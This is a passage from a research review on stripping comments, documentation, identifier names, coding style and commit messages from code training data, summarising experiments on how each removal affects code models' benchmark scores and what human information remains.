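With one attempt (pass@1), the model trained without comments did better in four of the six translation directions, and from Java to Python it scored 46.4% against 35.0%. With 25 attempts, the model trained with comments did better in four of the six, mostly by small margins. The pass@1 results therefore slightly favour stripping comments. But translation is an easier test for a model trained without them, because the input is a program and the model doesn't have to understand a written request.

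Ben Allal and colleagues tried roughly the opposite of stripping comments. They assumed good code is well documented, so they removed files in which comments made up less than 1% of the text. About 20% of the Python and Java files and 45% of the JavaScript files had no comments at all. They also removed files that were more than 80% comments, which they found were of poor quality. Together the two limits removed 20% of the data by volume.

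The effect was small. Scores on HumanEval problems rose by 0 to 2 points, while some Java scores fell on MBPP, another set of short programming problems. When the model had to fill in a missing line exactly, its score rose from 42% to 44% in Python and fell two points each in Java and JavaScript. The team still used the filter for its final model. The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of comments themselves, since files without any probably differ in other ways. Many may be machine-generated or hastily written, and removing them could explain the gain just as well.

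Song and colleagues come closest to the experiment one would want. They took Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on another 40 billion tokens of Python from StarCoder's data, in three versions:

| Further training data | Comment density | HumanEval pass@1 | MBPP pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.3% | 20.8% |
| Python without comments | 0% | 16.5% | 19.0% |
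| Python with its original comments | 21.9% | 17.1% | 20.4% |
| Python with generated comments added | 32.6% | 23.2% | 29.2% |

On HumanEval's 164 problems, the difference between training without comments and training with the original ones amounts to one problem (27 solved against 28). With ten attempts per problem, the gap was wider (34.2% against 39.1%). The comment-free corpus was also smaller (16.7 billion tokens instead of 20.8 billion), so 40 billion tokens of training covered each piece of code about 2.4 times instead of 1.9, which may have helped or hurt the model.

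Stripping did surprisingly little harm here, given that HumanEval states each problem in a docstring. After training on 40 billion tokens without docstrings, the model could still follow them. Llama 2 had already learned to read English before the experiment, and had very likely seen commented code as well. The result therefore shows that a model can train for a long time on stripped code without forgetting how to use comments. It doesn't show whether a model could learn to use them from a corpus that never had any, and nobody seems to have trained a large model from scratch to find out. TransCoder was trained from scratch, but it was small and never had to follow a written instruction.

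Adding comments had a much larger effect than removing them. To produce the extra comments, Song and colleagues had GPT-4 annotate a few thousand code samples, kept 4,394 good ones, and used them to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama to write comments. Their software copied every line of code unchanged and let the model write only the comments. The model could also mark a file as not worth commenting. Together with some cruder checks, this excluded about half of the 12.8 million files.

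Llama 2's gain may come partly from the knowledge of a stronger model, since Code Llama, which wrote the comments, solved 31% of the HumanEval problems before the experiment and Llama 2 only 12%. But Code Llama also improved on HumanEval when it trained on the files it had commented. On the half of the corpus that passed the filter, the extra comments raised its score from 33.5% to 39.0%, while its MBPP score fell from 44.8% to 43.0%.

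After the team fine-tuned Code Llama on instructions, the pattern reversed. The version with extra comments scored 65.9% on HumanEval, slightly below the 66.5% of a version trained on the ordinary corpus, but led on MBPP by 58.6% to 55.8%. The advantage is unreliable because it moved from one benchmark to the other after a short extra stage of training.

### Comments in the code that a model has to repair

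A comment can give a model information that the code doesn't contain. Vitale and colleagues give the example of a function whose only line is `return sorted(list)`. The function is correct if uppercase letters should come before lowercase ones, and wrong if the order should ignore case. A model can't tell which order is intended from the code alone, but a comment can provide that information.

Their experiment is the best recent evidence on comments in bug fixing, and it tests training and input separately. They collected 116,372 pairs of a faulty Java function and its corrected version. Only about a fifth had comments by developers, and some of those were of little help ("Argh!!! This method is WRONG!"). The researchers deleted them all and asked GPT-3.5 to write five sentences about each function: what it does, why it exists, how it works, how to use it, and which conditions hold before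 or after it runs. They then fine-tuned two models, CodeT5+ with 220 million parameters and DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion, once with these comments and once without, and tested each version on 11,637 functions. The score is the share of repairs identical to the developer's own:

| Model | Comments in fine-tuning | Test without comments | Test with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | No | 3.26% | 3.73% |
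| CodeT5+ | Yes | 2.78% | 9.80% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | No | 5.57% | 7.90% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | Yes | 5.09% | 12.77% |

When the test code had no comments, the models fine-tuned without comments did slightly better than those fine-tuned with them. When the test code had comments, the models fine-tuned without them made fewer exact repairs, 62% fewer for CodeT5+ and 38% fewer for DeepSeek-Coder. Most real projects contain comments, and a model trained on a stripped corpus will make poorer use of them.

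These figures probably exaggerate the loss. GPT-3.5 wrote the comments after reading the corrected function, so they sometimes nearly reveal the fix. Vitale and colleagues did this deliberately, to imitate a project whose developers document exactly what they intend. They also tested with comments generated from the faulty code, which only repeat what the code does and so don't help show that it is wrong. With these comments the benefit disappeared, and CodeT5+ fell from 3.26% to 2.92% in one version and from 2.78% to 2.67% in the other.

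The low scores are partly due to the strict measure, under which a correct repair fails if its wording differs from the developer's. Both models are also very small by current standards. GPT-4.1, given the same test without fine-tuning, improved from 6.11% exact repairs without comments to 8.63% with them, so a much larger model also benefits, though less. As with Llama 2, the fine-tuned models had already been pretrained, so the comparison covers only fine-tuning.

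The researchers had deleted the developers' own comments, so the study did not test them. Vitale and colleagues cite earlier work by van Dam and colleagues, who found that models did better at code completion when the code kept its original comments.

### Comments that a model writes while coding

Models also write comments, and each comment becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next line. If writing comments helps a model reason, a model that never learned to write them might lose that benefit, and tests that only measure reading would not detect the loss.

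In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) first looked for a link between commenting and success in 88 models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, and found a negligible one. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 81.0% of the problems with comments making up 0.1% of its output, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 81.5% with comments making up 71.4%. Among the 16 models that solved more than 80%, four wrote almost no comments and five wrote output that was more than 30% comments. Better models gave reasons for their choices somewhat more often, but that comparison covered only 13 models, so the trend could be due to chance.

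The researchers then intervened. They had three strong models write a block of comments at the top of each solution, and placed this block at the start of a weaker model's answer, which the weaker model had to continue. Across four weaker models the effects on pass@1 were large:

- Comments from a correct solution raised it by 17.2 percentage points on average.
- The same lines in random order kept about two thirds of this gain.
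- Comments with one key step changed to a wrong one brought the score back to roughly where it had been without any help.
- Comments about a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points, which is worse than random text of the same length (17.9 points).

Comments help when they contain a correct idea that the model lacked, but models also tend to follow nonsensical comments. Correct comments also helped on balance with Java classes inside real projects, where they turned 41 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures.

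A model may not gain as much from writing its own comments as from outside comments. Pan and colleagues tried nine different instructions about comments on 14 models, and the best result among the four weaker models recovered only about 24% of the gain from outside comments. The instruction most relevant to stripping forbids all comments. With that instruction, ten of the 14 models showed no significant change and the other four got worse, including Gemma-4-E4B by 14.5 points and GPT-5.4-Nano by 13.5. The largest losses were in models that normally put a block of comments before their code.

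A model trained on a comment-free corpus might not be harmed in the same way, since it would never have learned the habit that the instruction suppresses. It might also reason in a separate text before the program, as Nemotron presumably does. But that text is also prose, so stripping comments to get a model without human language would only shift that language from the comments to the reasoning.

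Banning comments in the output does nothing for the safety aim, because the model keeps everything it has learned about people.

### Which part of a manual helps

Documentation outside the code matters most when a model has to use an unfamiliar library. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* with 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries. Each function's documentation page has a prose description, a list of parameters and a code example. Given some lines of code and their expected output, a model had to supply the missing function call. In one condition, a search program first fetched the five pages that best matched the task.

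These pages raised the four models' average pass rate from 19% to 57% for the database library Ibis, and to 74% when the models were given exactly the right page. Even for Pandas, a popular library that must have appeared often in the models' training data, the rate rose from 56% to 80%.

The team then deleted one part of the pages at a time. Without the example code, pass rates fell by 58% to 75% relative to the full pages, depending on the model. Without the prose description, they changed by −10% to +3%, and removing the parameter list made hardly any difference. These results seem to support keeping the code and removing the prose.

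However, the team had built the tasks from those same examples, so any page that kept its example contained the answer. Much of the loss also came from the search, which compared code with code and rarely found the right page once the example was gone. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) describes a different kind of retrieval, in which the model first drafts a call to a cloud service and the search program uses the draft to look up similar calls.

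Chen and colleagues dealt with the first problem in a smaller test. They took 133 functions from the machine-learning library Ivy that have more than one example, gave the models the right page, and made sure that its example differed from the task:

| Model | No page | Full page | Page without example | Example only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.6% | 83.5% | 84.2% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.6% | 78.9% | 82.7% | 74.4% |
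| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.4% | 66.2% | 78.2% | 62.4% |
| R1-Qwen32B | 57.9% | 85.0% | 83.5% | 74.4% |

Now four of the five models did better without the example, because they tended to copy its usage even where the task called for something else. The description and parameter list together beat the example alone in every row. This suggests that an example is most useful when it shows nearly what the programmer wants, and that prose is most useful when the programmer wants something new. The results on Ivy may slightly overstate how much prose helps, since its functions resemble those of well-known libraries and a model can guess much of their usage from their names.

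These results concern documentation that a model reads while it works. No one seems to have published an experiment comparing a model trained on manuals with one trained without them. The results still suggest that supplying the relevant page when the model needs it could partly make up for removing manuals from the training corpus. The model would still need to learn to read technical prose from other training data.

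Chen and colleagues also used reference pages, which contain less about people than almost any other documentation. A parameter list, for example, describes what a function accepts and returns. A model can learn much more about people from tutorials and README files, which reflect their writers' guesses about what will confuse a beginner, but the experiment did not include these. A developer could reasonably keep the reference pages and drop the tutorials.

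### Rewriting comments so that they describe only the code

Rewriting comments is a middle course between keeping and deleting them. Dev's remark about Jonas and the kitchen clock could become "Uses local time, so that the reminder stays at the same hour when the clocks change." This removes the colleague and the older users but keeps the technical reason, whereas redaction would at most replace Jonas's name.

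To write this sentence, a model must see the original comment. Deleting the old comments first and having a model write new ones from the bare code looks safer, because no personal remark can be carried over. But the new comments can't include a reason that only the old ones gave. From Dev's code, a model can tell that the function calculates tomorrow's date in the patient's home time zone, and it may guess why. It could only guess why `return sorted(list)` sorts the list.

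How much this matters probably depends on how the comments are used. In training, even a comment that restates the code shows a model which words go with which operations, which may be why the comments that Song and colleagues generated helped. Vitale and colleagues generated such comments from faulty code and found them useless as input to a bug-fixing model.

Vitale and colleagues also offer some evidence on which comments are useful. They estimated how much each word of the input contributed to the repairs, and for both models the sentences on how a function works contributed most. These are also the least personal of the five kinds, while sentences on why a function exists and how to use it are more likely to mention somebody's needs. When the researchers removed the "how" sentences and kept the rest, CodeT5+ still made 91% more exact repairs than the version that never had comments,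 but fewer than with all five kinds. The experiment most relevant to stripping, which would keep only the impersonal sentences, is still missing. Its result might also look too good if the "how" sentences again came from the corrected code, because they are the most likely to reveal the repair.

Comments generated by a language model can put human content back into a corpus. Song and colleagues give an example in which a model had to comment a short program called "Save the Prisoner", which counts sweets as they go round a circle. The code doesn't mention an execution, but the model explained the whole program as a story about prisoners who stand in a circle and wait to be executed, one per minute. It had learned from human writing what tends to happen to prisoners, and a model trained on many such comments would learn this too.

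That model was untuned, and the fine-tuned generator should do this less often. In a check of 400 samples, Vitale and colleagues found that 93% of GPT-3.5's comments fitted their intended category, and the median accuracy score was 4 out of 5. That is decent, but a corpus of trillions of tokens would still contain millions of errors. A second model could reject comments that mention people, but it would also have to reject confident explanations of the wrong problem, which are harder to spot. Even an accurate, impersonal comment shows what its writer expected a reader to find difficult.

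Computing power is a relatively small obstacle to rewriting comments. By the usual rule of thumb, running a model over a token takes about a third as much computation as training it on that token. A rewriter with 7 billion parameters that reads the whole corpus once would therefore need about a third of the computation used to train a model of that size on the same text, and well under 1% of the computation used to train a model a hundred times larger. Writing the new comments adds to this, because a model produces text one token at a time and uses the hardware less efficiently. Song and colleagues call the overhead considerable, even though they commented only Python code.

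## Identifier names and coding style: what remains when the prose is gone

A corpus without comments, docstrings or manuals still contains a great many English words, because programmers use them to name things. Take an invented function from an office's time-keeping software:

```
def flag_late_employee(employee, shift, warnings):
    delay = employee.clocked_in - shift.starts_at
    if delay > timedelta(minutes=5) and not employee.has_sick_note:
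        payroll_name = employee.maiden_name or employee.surname
        warnings.append((payroll_name, employee.manager))
```

From these five lines a model can learn that the office records when its staff arrive, that it forgives five minutes, that illness is an excuse if there is a note, and that latecomers end up on a list next to their manager. The field `maiden_name` shows that some people change their surname when they marry, and the line around it suggests that payroll prefers the old one. A redaction tool would find nothing to replace, since the function contains no personal data. With the names gone, it looks like this:

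```
def f(a, b, c):
    d = a.p - b.q
    if d > timedelta(minutes=5) and not a.r:
        e = a.s or a.t
        c.append((e, a.u))
```

The function still compares a time difference with five minutes, but it no longer contains any trace of marriage, illness or management. Anyone who has worked in an office might guess that it checks for lateness, though the same code would suit a train timetable or a slow server.

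Renaming identifiers doesn't change data structures or values. If every record but one in a staff database points to another record of the same type, a model could still recognise a hierarchy with somebody at the top. A comparison with 18 or 67 may well concern someone's age. Names in quotation marks are harder to rename, because a program that reads `row["maiden_name"]` from a database fails if a tool changes the name in the code but not in the database.

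### Models that read renamed code

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested how much four large models depend on names. They used Python classes from the benchmark ClassEval, where the median variable name has about eight characters, and contest solutions from LiveCodeBench, where it has about two. They renamed the identifiers in four ways, none of which changes what a program does:

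- neutral placeholders, such as `class1` and `var2`
- strings of similar characters that are hard to tell apart
- terms from an unrelated field, such as `adrenaline_fd`
- misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up

The models had to summarise the code, and GPT-4o scored the summaries from 0 to 100:

| Model | Classes, original names | Classes, renamed | Contest code, original names | Contest code, renamed |
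|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

One of the classes implements the game Minesweeper. With the original names, GPT-4o recognised the game and described how a player wins. After the renaming, it described the changes to the grid line by line and never mentioned a game. The renaming did much less harm with contest code, probably because the original names carried little information and the algorithms are well known.

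The loss on classes is partly what someone removing human content wants. If the file shows only a grid of numbers, a model trained on it won't learn from it that people play Minesweeper, which is a fact about people. But the same model would presumably do poorly if a user asked it to change how the mines work.

Predicting what a program outputs shouldn't depend on names at all, but the models got worse at this too. Le and colleagues selected the more complex programs, 37 classes and 96 contest solutions, and ran each five times. Averaged over the four models, pass@1 was:

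| Names | Classes | Contest code |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Neutral placeholders | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Strings that look alike | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Terms from another field | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Misleading names | 81.1% | 87.2% |

A removal tool would use neutral placeholders, which lowered scores by about 4 points on classes and 7 on contest code. Look-alike strings lowered scores the most, but some of that drop must come from mixing up variables rather than from missing their meaning. Misleading names lowered scores on contest code less than neutral ones did, which is hard to explain if the models relied mainly on what the names mean.

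Le and colleagues attribute part of the loss to memorised answers that are no longer triggered once the names change. A model trained on a contest solution together with its test cases may reproduce the answer when given the original names. To check this, they had GPT-4o write new inputs that lead to different outputs, and counted how often a model still gave the old output. On contest code with its original names, GPT-4o did so 13 times and Llama 4 Maverick 9 times. When strings that look alike replaced the names, both counts fell to 5. With misleading names, they fell to 2 and 3 respectively.

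Familiar names therefore seem to trigger remembered answers in some models. To that extent, the scores on ordinary code were too high, and the lower scores after renaming don't reflect a loss of skill. But DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on the contest code, and its score there still fell 7.5 points when the names were replaced with strings that look alike, so memory cannot explain all of the drops.

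A model can also use a name to work out what a program does without tracing the code. In *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) asked a model what a short Java program prints. The model identified the formula from the method name `binomialCoefficient` and answered 3. When the researchers replaced the names and added some useless code, the model traced the program step by step and again answered 3.

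Such changes lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points on questions with two possible answers, across four models and two benchmarks. The figures combine the effects of renaming, dead code and two changes to the program's structure, so the share due to names is unknown. Steering the models' attention towards the statements that determine the output recovered much of the loss without retraining, so the models apparently still had most of the skill but attended to the wrong parts of the code.

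Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared seven small models with results from 50 computer science students, who had predicted the outputs of 20 functions of fewer than 15 lines. Four of the models scored below 14% whatever the names were. The others and the students had these scores:

| | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
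| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6% | 23.4% | 12.4% |

Uninformative names made almost no difference to the students or to the two best models, and Llama even improved. Misleading names lowered the two best models' scores by 11 to 12 points but the students' by only about 2. The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the original ones (55.6% against 40.5%), though there were probably too few of them for this to mean much. There is no reason to build a removal tool that inserts misleading names, so the middle column is the relevant one, at least for short functions. Names may matter more in a long program, where a reader has to keep track of many variables at once.

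### Models that train on renamed code

All these models were trained on ordinary code and were only tested on code with altered names. A model trained on a renamed corpus might do better, because it would have been trained with placeholders, or worse, because it would never have learned how the words in a request relate to code.

Nobody seems to have trained a large model on renamed code alone. The nearest thing is an experiment with small ones. Chirkova and Troshin (2020), in *Empirical Study of Transformers for Source Code*, trained six-layer networks from scratch on code from two collections of 150,000 files each, one in Python and one in JavaScript. One set of networks saw the original code. For the other, the researchers replaced every name that a programmer had chosen with a placeholder, and used the same placeholder wherever the name recurred, so that a network could still follow a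 variable through the program. They trained separate networks for three tasks, each with its own measure of success:

| Task | Python, original | Python, renamed | JavaScript, original | JavaScript, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and repair a wrongly used variable | 81.6% | 81.7% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| Complete the code | 54.6% | 58.8% | 64.2% | 60.8% |
| Suggest a name for a function | 35.7% | 25.3% | 24.6% | 13.7% |

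The networks trained on renamed code repaired wrongly used variables at least as well as those trained on original code, although the names no longer indicated what any variable was for. They also did better at completing Python, but probably only because the networks trained on original code had a fixed vocabulary. About a quarter of the values in that code, mostly names, were outside the vocabulary, so those networks could never predict them. Current models build rare names out of pieces of words, so they don't have this limitation.

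Naming a function was much harder without names to go by. The network trained on renamed code predicted "read" for a function that counts the lines in a file and "get all" for one that counts words. Even these networks still contained some human language, because they had learned to produce names that people had given to other functions.

The results suggest that a model can learn how values move through a program without the names people give them. But Chirkova and Troshin did not test whether a model could write a program from a request, which is what most users want from a code model. If someone typed "flag employees who arrive late" to a model trained only on code with placeholder names, those words would never have appeared next to code in its training data.

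A model that has already seen ordinary code can often guess the missing names. *NatGen* (Chakraborty, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) altered code in six ways and trained a model to restore the programmer's version. The model removed inserted dead code in about 99% of cases. Renaming was the hardest change to reverse, and the model restored the original in only about 40% of cases, even though some variables in each program had kept their names. That is still a fairly high recovery rate for a removal method, and it suggests that renaming code in midtraining or fine-tuning does little to stop a model from recovering names it saw in pretraining.

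### ObscuraCoder: renamed code as an extra

The best evidence that renamed code is good training material comes from Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ObscuraCoder*. They wrote a tool that replaces the names of variables, functions and classes with placeholders such as `VAR_3`, and ran it on source files in seven languages from The Stack to produce about 55 million pairs of original and renamed files. The share of names they replaced varied from file to file but never exceeded 90%, so that the model always had some clues to the rest. In about a quarter of the files, they also replaced the names of imported libraries. These files no longer run, but the model has to identify each library from how the code uses it.

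The team then trained models of four sizes on about 272 billion tokens each. The training data included ordinary text, ordinary code, renamed code on its own (30 billion tokens) and pairs of original and renamed code (58 billion). In half of the pairs, the model had to produce the renamed version from the original, and in the other half it did the reverse. For comparison, the team trained models of the same sizes on the same number of tokens, but replaced the renamed code and pairs with more ordinary code.

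BigCodeBench, which tests whether a model can use software libraries, and MultiPL-E, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages, gave these pass@1 scores:

| Parameters | BigCodeBench, ordinary training | BigCodeBench, with renamed code | MultiPL-E, ordinary training | MultiPL-E, with renamed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 million | 2.1% | 2.6% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 491 million | 2.8% | 3.0% | 5.8% | 8.8% |
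| 1.2 billion | 8.0% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 18.3% |
| 2.8 billion | 10.8% | 14.8% | 16.7% | 23.6% |

The largest model also improved from 34.7% to 45.3% on HumanEval problems with altered formatting. On detecting defective code, where the team fine-tuned all models first, the gain was less than one point.

Paul and colleagues also trained models with an older method, DOBF, in which the model is given renamed code and only has to list the original names. At 2.8 billion parameters, this gave 20.3% on MultiPL-E, about halfway between ordinary training and ObscuraCoder. Training the finished ordinary model of that size on 8 billion tokens of pairs raised its MultiPL-E score only from 16.7% to 17.9% and didn't raise its BigCodeBench score. The small gain could be because the pairs were added late or because there were too few of them, since 8 billion tokens is less than a tenth of the renamed material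 ObscuraCoder was trained on.

Pairing leaves every original name in ObscuraCoder's training data, though, and half of the pairs trained the model to infer names from the surrounding code. If the time-keeping function were in its corpus, the model would be trained to infer that `VAR_3` is somebody's maiden name. For Kumar and Garrabrant's purpose, this may be worse than ordinary training.

The experiment does show that a model can spend about a third of its training on code with many of its names missing, or on pairs that include such code, and become better at programming. Renamed files don't in themselves make a corpus poor training material. The remaining difficulty is vocabulary, and a developer could reduce it by renaming selectively. Words such as `index`, `buffer` and `parse` convey almost nothing about people and could stay, while `employee` might become `record` and `maiden_name`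 might become `field_2`. A language model could sort names into the two groups, with some mistakes over words like `child` and `parent`, which usually refer to positions in a tree. No one appears to have trained a model on such a corpus.

### Recognising an author by style

Code also contains traces of the person who wrote it. Some programmers prefer `while` loops to `for` loops, or write one long function where others write five short ones. Code stylometry is the study of such habits, usually to find out who wrote an anonymous program.

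In *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015) trained a classifier on C++ programs from Google Code Jam, a programming competition, using eight files of about 70 lines each per contestant. The classifier correctly identified the author of an unseen file 98% of the time with 250 candidates and about 93% of the time with 1,600. Programmers were easier to identify when they were more skilled or were solving harder problems.

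These conditions are favourable because every contestant works alone and the classifier only chooses from a list that includes the true author. A later partial replication fell well short of the 98%. In a company project, several people may edit the same function and an automatic tool may format it, so the figures probably overstate what an attacker could do with most files in The Stack.

The classifier started with about 120,000 features, of which the team kept the 928 most useful:

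| Kind of feature | Share of the 928 | Example | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 1% | Tabs or spaces | Run a formatting tool |
| Words and counts | 55% | How often a name or keyword occurs | Rename identifiers; keywords stay |
| Syntax | 44% | How often the author puts one construct directly inside another, such as a `return` inside an `if` | Rewrite the program |

The most informative features were pairs of neighbouring nodes in the syntax tree, which represents how a program's parts fit together. In most cases these pairs alone identified authors about as well as the full set of features did. Many of the pairs must include words from the program, some of them names, because the tree's 58 node types allow at most 3,364 ordered pairs and the team counted about 45,000. The result therefore doesn't show that renaming has little effect. The team's report that accuracy stayed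 high on code that had gone through commercial obfuscators is better evidence that style survives renaming.

Compilation, which turns source code into instructions for the processor, normally discards variable names and all layout. Yet a Chaos Computer Club notice for a talk on the follow-up work gives an accuracy of 65% in identifying which of 100 programmers wrote a compiled program. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (Caliskan and colleagues, 2015) concludes that programmers who want to stay anonymous need "extreme countermeasures".

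Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code*, tried to anonymise code by 30 developers by standardising it, imitating someone else's style, or obfuscating it. Each method worked well against an attacker who didn't know about the protection, but much less well against one who did and had trained on protected code. The most effective was an obfuscator called Tigress, which rewrites programs far more thoroughly than renaming does, but the attacker still identified up to 24% of the developers, compared with about 3% by guessing.

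Horlboge and colleagues also prove that no tool can protect authors perfectly. They call a program *k*-anonymous if an attribution method gives the true author exactly the same confidence as at least *k* − 1 others, and universally *k*-anonymous if this holds for every possible method. Suppose a tool *Y* could make any program universally *k*-anonymous without changing what it does. Take two programs, *p* and *q*, that do the same thing but have different authors. If *Y*(*p*) and *Y*(*q*) differed anywhere, some attribution method could use that difference to tell the authors apart, so *Y* has to turn both into the same text. If *p* and *q* do different things, *Y* has to give different texts, because it preserves behaviour. Therefore

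*Y*(*p*) = *Y*(*q*) if and only if *p* and *q* do the same thing

Anyone with such a tool could tell whether two programs are equivalent by comparing its outputs for each. Mathematicians have shown that no algorithm can decide this for all programs, so the tool cannot exist.

The proof concerns protection against every possible attacker, which is more than most developers need. In practice, the team hid authors almost completely from particular attribution methods by finding and removing identifying features one by one. This worked because the team knew which methods the attacker would use, which a company that publishes a corpus does not know.

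### Hiding the author and keeping the model ignorant

A programmer's style alone matters about as little for Kumar and Garrabrant's purpose as a stray email address. Obfuscating the time-keeping function with Tigress could make its author hard to identify, but if `maiden_name` and `has_sick_note` remained, a model could still learn how the office treats its staff. Replacing those names with placeholders removes most of the information about the office but leaves the author's habits of nesting and looping.

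A developer who cares only about the safety aim can therefore ignore style and focus on names, strings and revealing numbers. One who also wants to protect authors would have to restructure the code. A language model could do that, but it would replace the author's style with its own. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (2026) examines how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can disguise an author in this way.

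Style could matter for safety if a model combined it with other records. If the model can tell from style which files Dev wrote, and has also read Jonas's reviews of them, it might learn which of Dev's mistakes Jonas tends to miss. Without the reviews, it could still group the files by author but would have no information about how anyone judged them.

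## Commit messages: OctoPack, Seed-Coder and Kimi-Dev

Comments and names belong to a file as it stands at one moment. A commit records how the file changed, and its message is often the only place where the programmer wrote down why. In a project that uses sign-off lines, in which contributors declare that they may submit the code, the record of Dev's fix to the medicine app could begin like this:

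```
Author: Dev Anand <dev@medicine.example>
Date:   Tue Apr 2 02:14:09 2024 +0200

    Keep reminders at local time when clocks change (sorry, Marta)

    Signed-off-by: Dev Anand <dev@medicine.example>
    Reviewed-by: Jonas Weber <jonas@medicine.example>
```

In a commit, the changed lines follow the message. Model builders like commits because they pair a stated intention with an edit that carries it out, and programmers have written millions of them for free.

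The author and date are easy to remove because Git stores them in separate fields. A tool can leave them out without a detector or false alarms. Removing the date also removes its time zone, which hints at where Dev lives. Sign-off lines are part of the message, but their wording is fixed, so a search pattern can find them. The first line of the message is harder to clean because it contains both the purpose of the change and an apology to a user.

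### OctoPack: messages that read like instructions

Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *OctoPack*, started from a public archive of GitHub activity up to 2016. They kept commits that change a single file and dropped those with stock messages such as "update", "no message" or "first commit". The result, CommitPack, was far larger than they needed for fine-tuning, so they cut it down to a set called CommitPackFT:

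| | CommitPack | CommitPackFT |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 57.7 million | about 700,000 |
| Size | 3.7 TB | 1.5 GB |
| Programming languages | 350 | 277 |
| Average message | 8.7 words | 9.9 words |
| Average file before the change | 3,270 words | 59 words |

To stay in the smaller set, a commit had to pass rules about the first line of its message and the length of its code. The main ones were:

- The message starts with a capital letter and with a verb from a fixed list, such as "add", "fix" or "rename".
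- It has at least five words.
- It contains no link, issue number or file name.
- It contains no sign-off, no "I'm" or "I've", no "code review" and no "thanks to" someone "for" something.
- The old and new code together have between 50 and 768 tokens.

A cleaning step also deleted text in brackets at the start or end of a message. Dev's commit would have failed because "keep" is not on the list of verbs. If he had started with "Use local time", the commit could have passed, and the cleaning step would probably have deleted the apology.

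In OctoPack, Muennighoff and colleagues selected commit messages that resemble a user's instructions to a model. Their rules incidentally remove much human content, since messages that thank someone or use the first person don't sound like instructions. A message such as "Fix crash for users with Hebrew names" still gets through. Only 1.2% of the commits survived. The paper gives no breakdown by rule, but the rules about length and verbs may account for most of the loss, and a filter that used only the rules about people would keep far more.

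The team fine-tuned StarCoder on several mixtures, using about 5,000 commits in the runs that included them. They tested three skills in Python. For fixing, the model received a function with a planted bug and the tests it should pass. For explaining, the model described a function and then had to rebuild it from its own description. For writing, it solved the ordinary HumanEval problems. The pass@1 scores were:

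| Fine-tuning data | Fixing | Explaining | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 0.0% | 33.6% |
| Chat dialogues | 23.1% | 34.5% | 46.4% |
| Chat dialogues and existing code benchmarks | 28.4% | 28.4% | 45.0% |
| Chat dialogues and commits | 30.4% | 35.1% | 46.2% |

Adding commits to the chat dialogues raised the fixing score by 7 points and hardly affected the other two scores. The existing code benchmarks gave most of that gain without any commits, but the model then explained code less well.

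It is also unclear whether the messages contributed to the gain, because nobody trained a version on the same commits with the messages removed. The bug-fixing test gives the model no description of the bug, so skill at reading messages would help little. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the commits taught the model to make small, targeted changes, which it could have learned from the edits alone.

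StarCoder had already trained on commits during pretraining. When OctoPack presented the bug-fixing problems in the format of those commits (old code, message, new code), StarCoder solved 32.7% of the Python problems without fine-tuning, more than the best fine-tuned version did. The fine-tuning scores therefore show only the effect of adding more commits.

To test commits in pretraining, OctoPack trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model from scratch on CommitPack alone. After 131 billion tokens, it fixed 3.2% of the Python functions. SantaCoder, which has the same design and was trained for as long on ordinary files, fixed 6.5%. The CommitPack model had to learn six programming languages instead of three, and both scores are so low that the difference means little.

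OctoPack also tested loss masking, in which a model reads certain tokens but isn't trained to produce them. With the inputs masked, including the commit messages and the old code, the model scored 29.8% on fixing code, 31.2% on explaining it and 47.8% on writing it. A model can apparently use commit messages without learning to write them, though its explanations get somewhat worse. It still learns what people's messages imply about the code they want, so masking achieves less than removal for Kumar and Garrabrant's purpose.

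### Seed-Coder: from a message to the changed files

ByteDance used commits on a much larger scale. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes its family of 8-billion-parameter models, whose training data includes 74 million commits from 140,000 repositories. Each repository had at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of activity. After cleaning, the commits came to about 100 billion tokens, or roughly 1,350 per commit.

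ByteDance turned each commit into an exercise. The model receives:

1. the commit message
2. the project's README file as it was before the change
3. a list of the project's directories
4. the five files that a keyword search ranks as most relevant

The model then has to predict which files the developer changed and what the changes were. This is much closer to a programmer's job than CommitPack's single-file edits, because the model first has to find the right place in the project. The task doesn't use the author's name or the date.

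Without the commit message, a model given this format would have to guess from the project alone what somebody wanted to change next, which is usually impossible. A developer who strips the messages must either drop the format or replace them with another description of the task.

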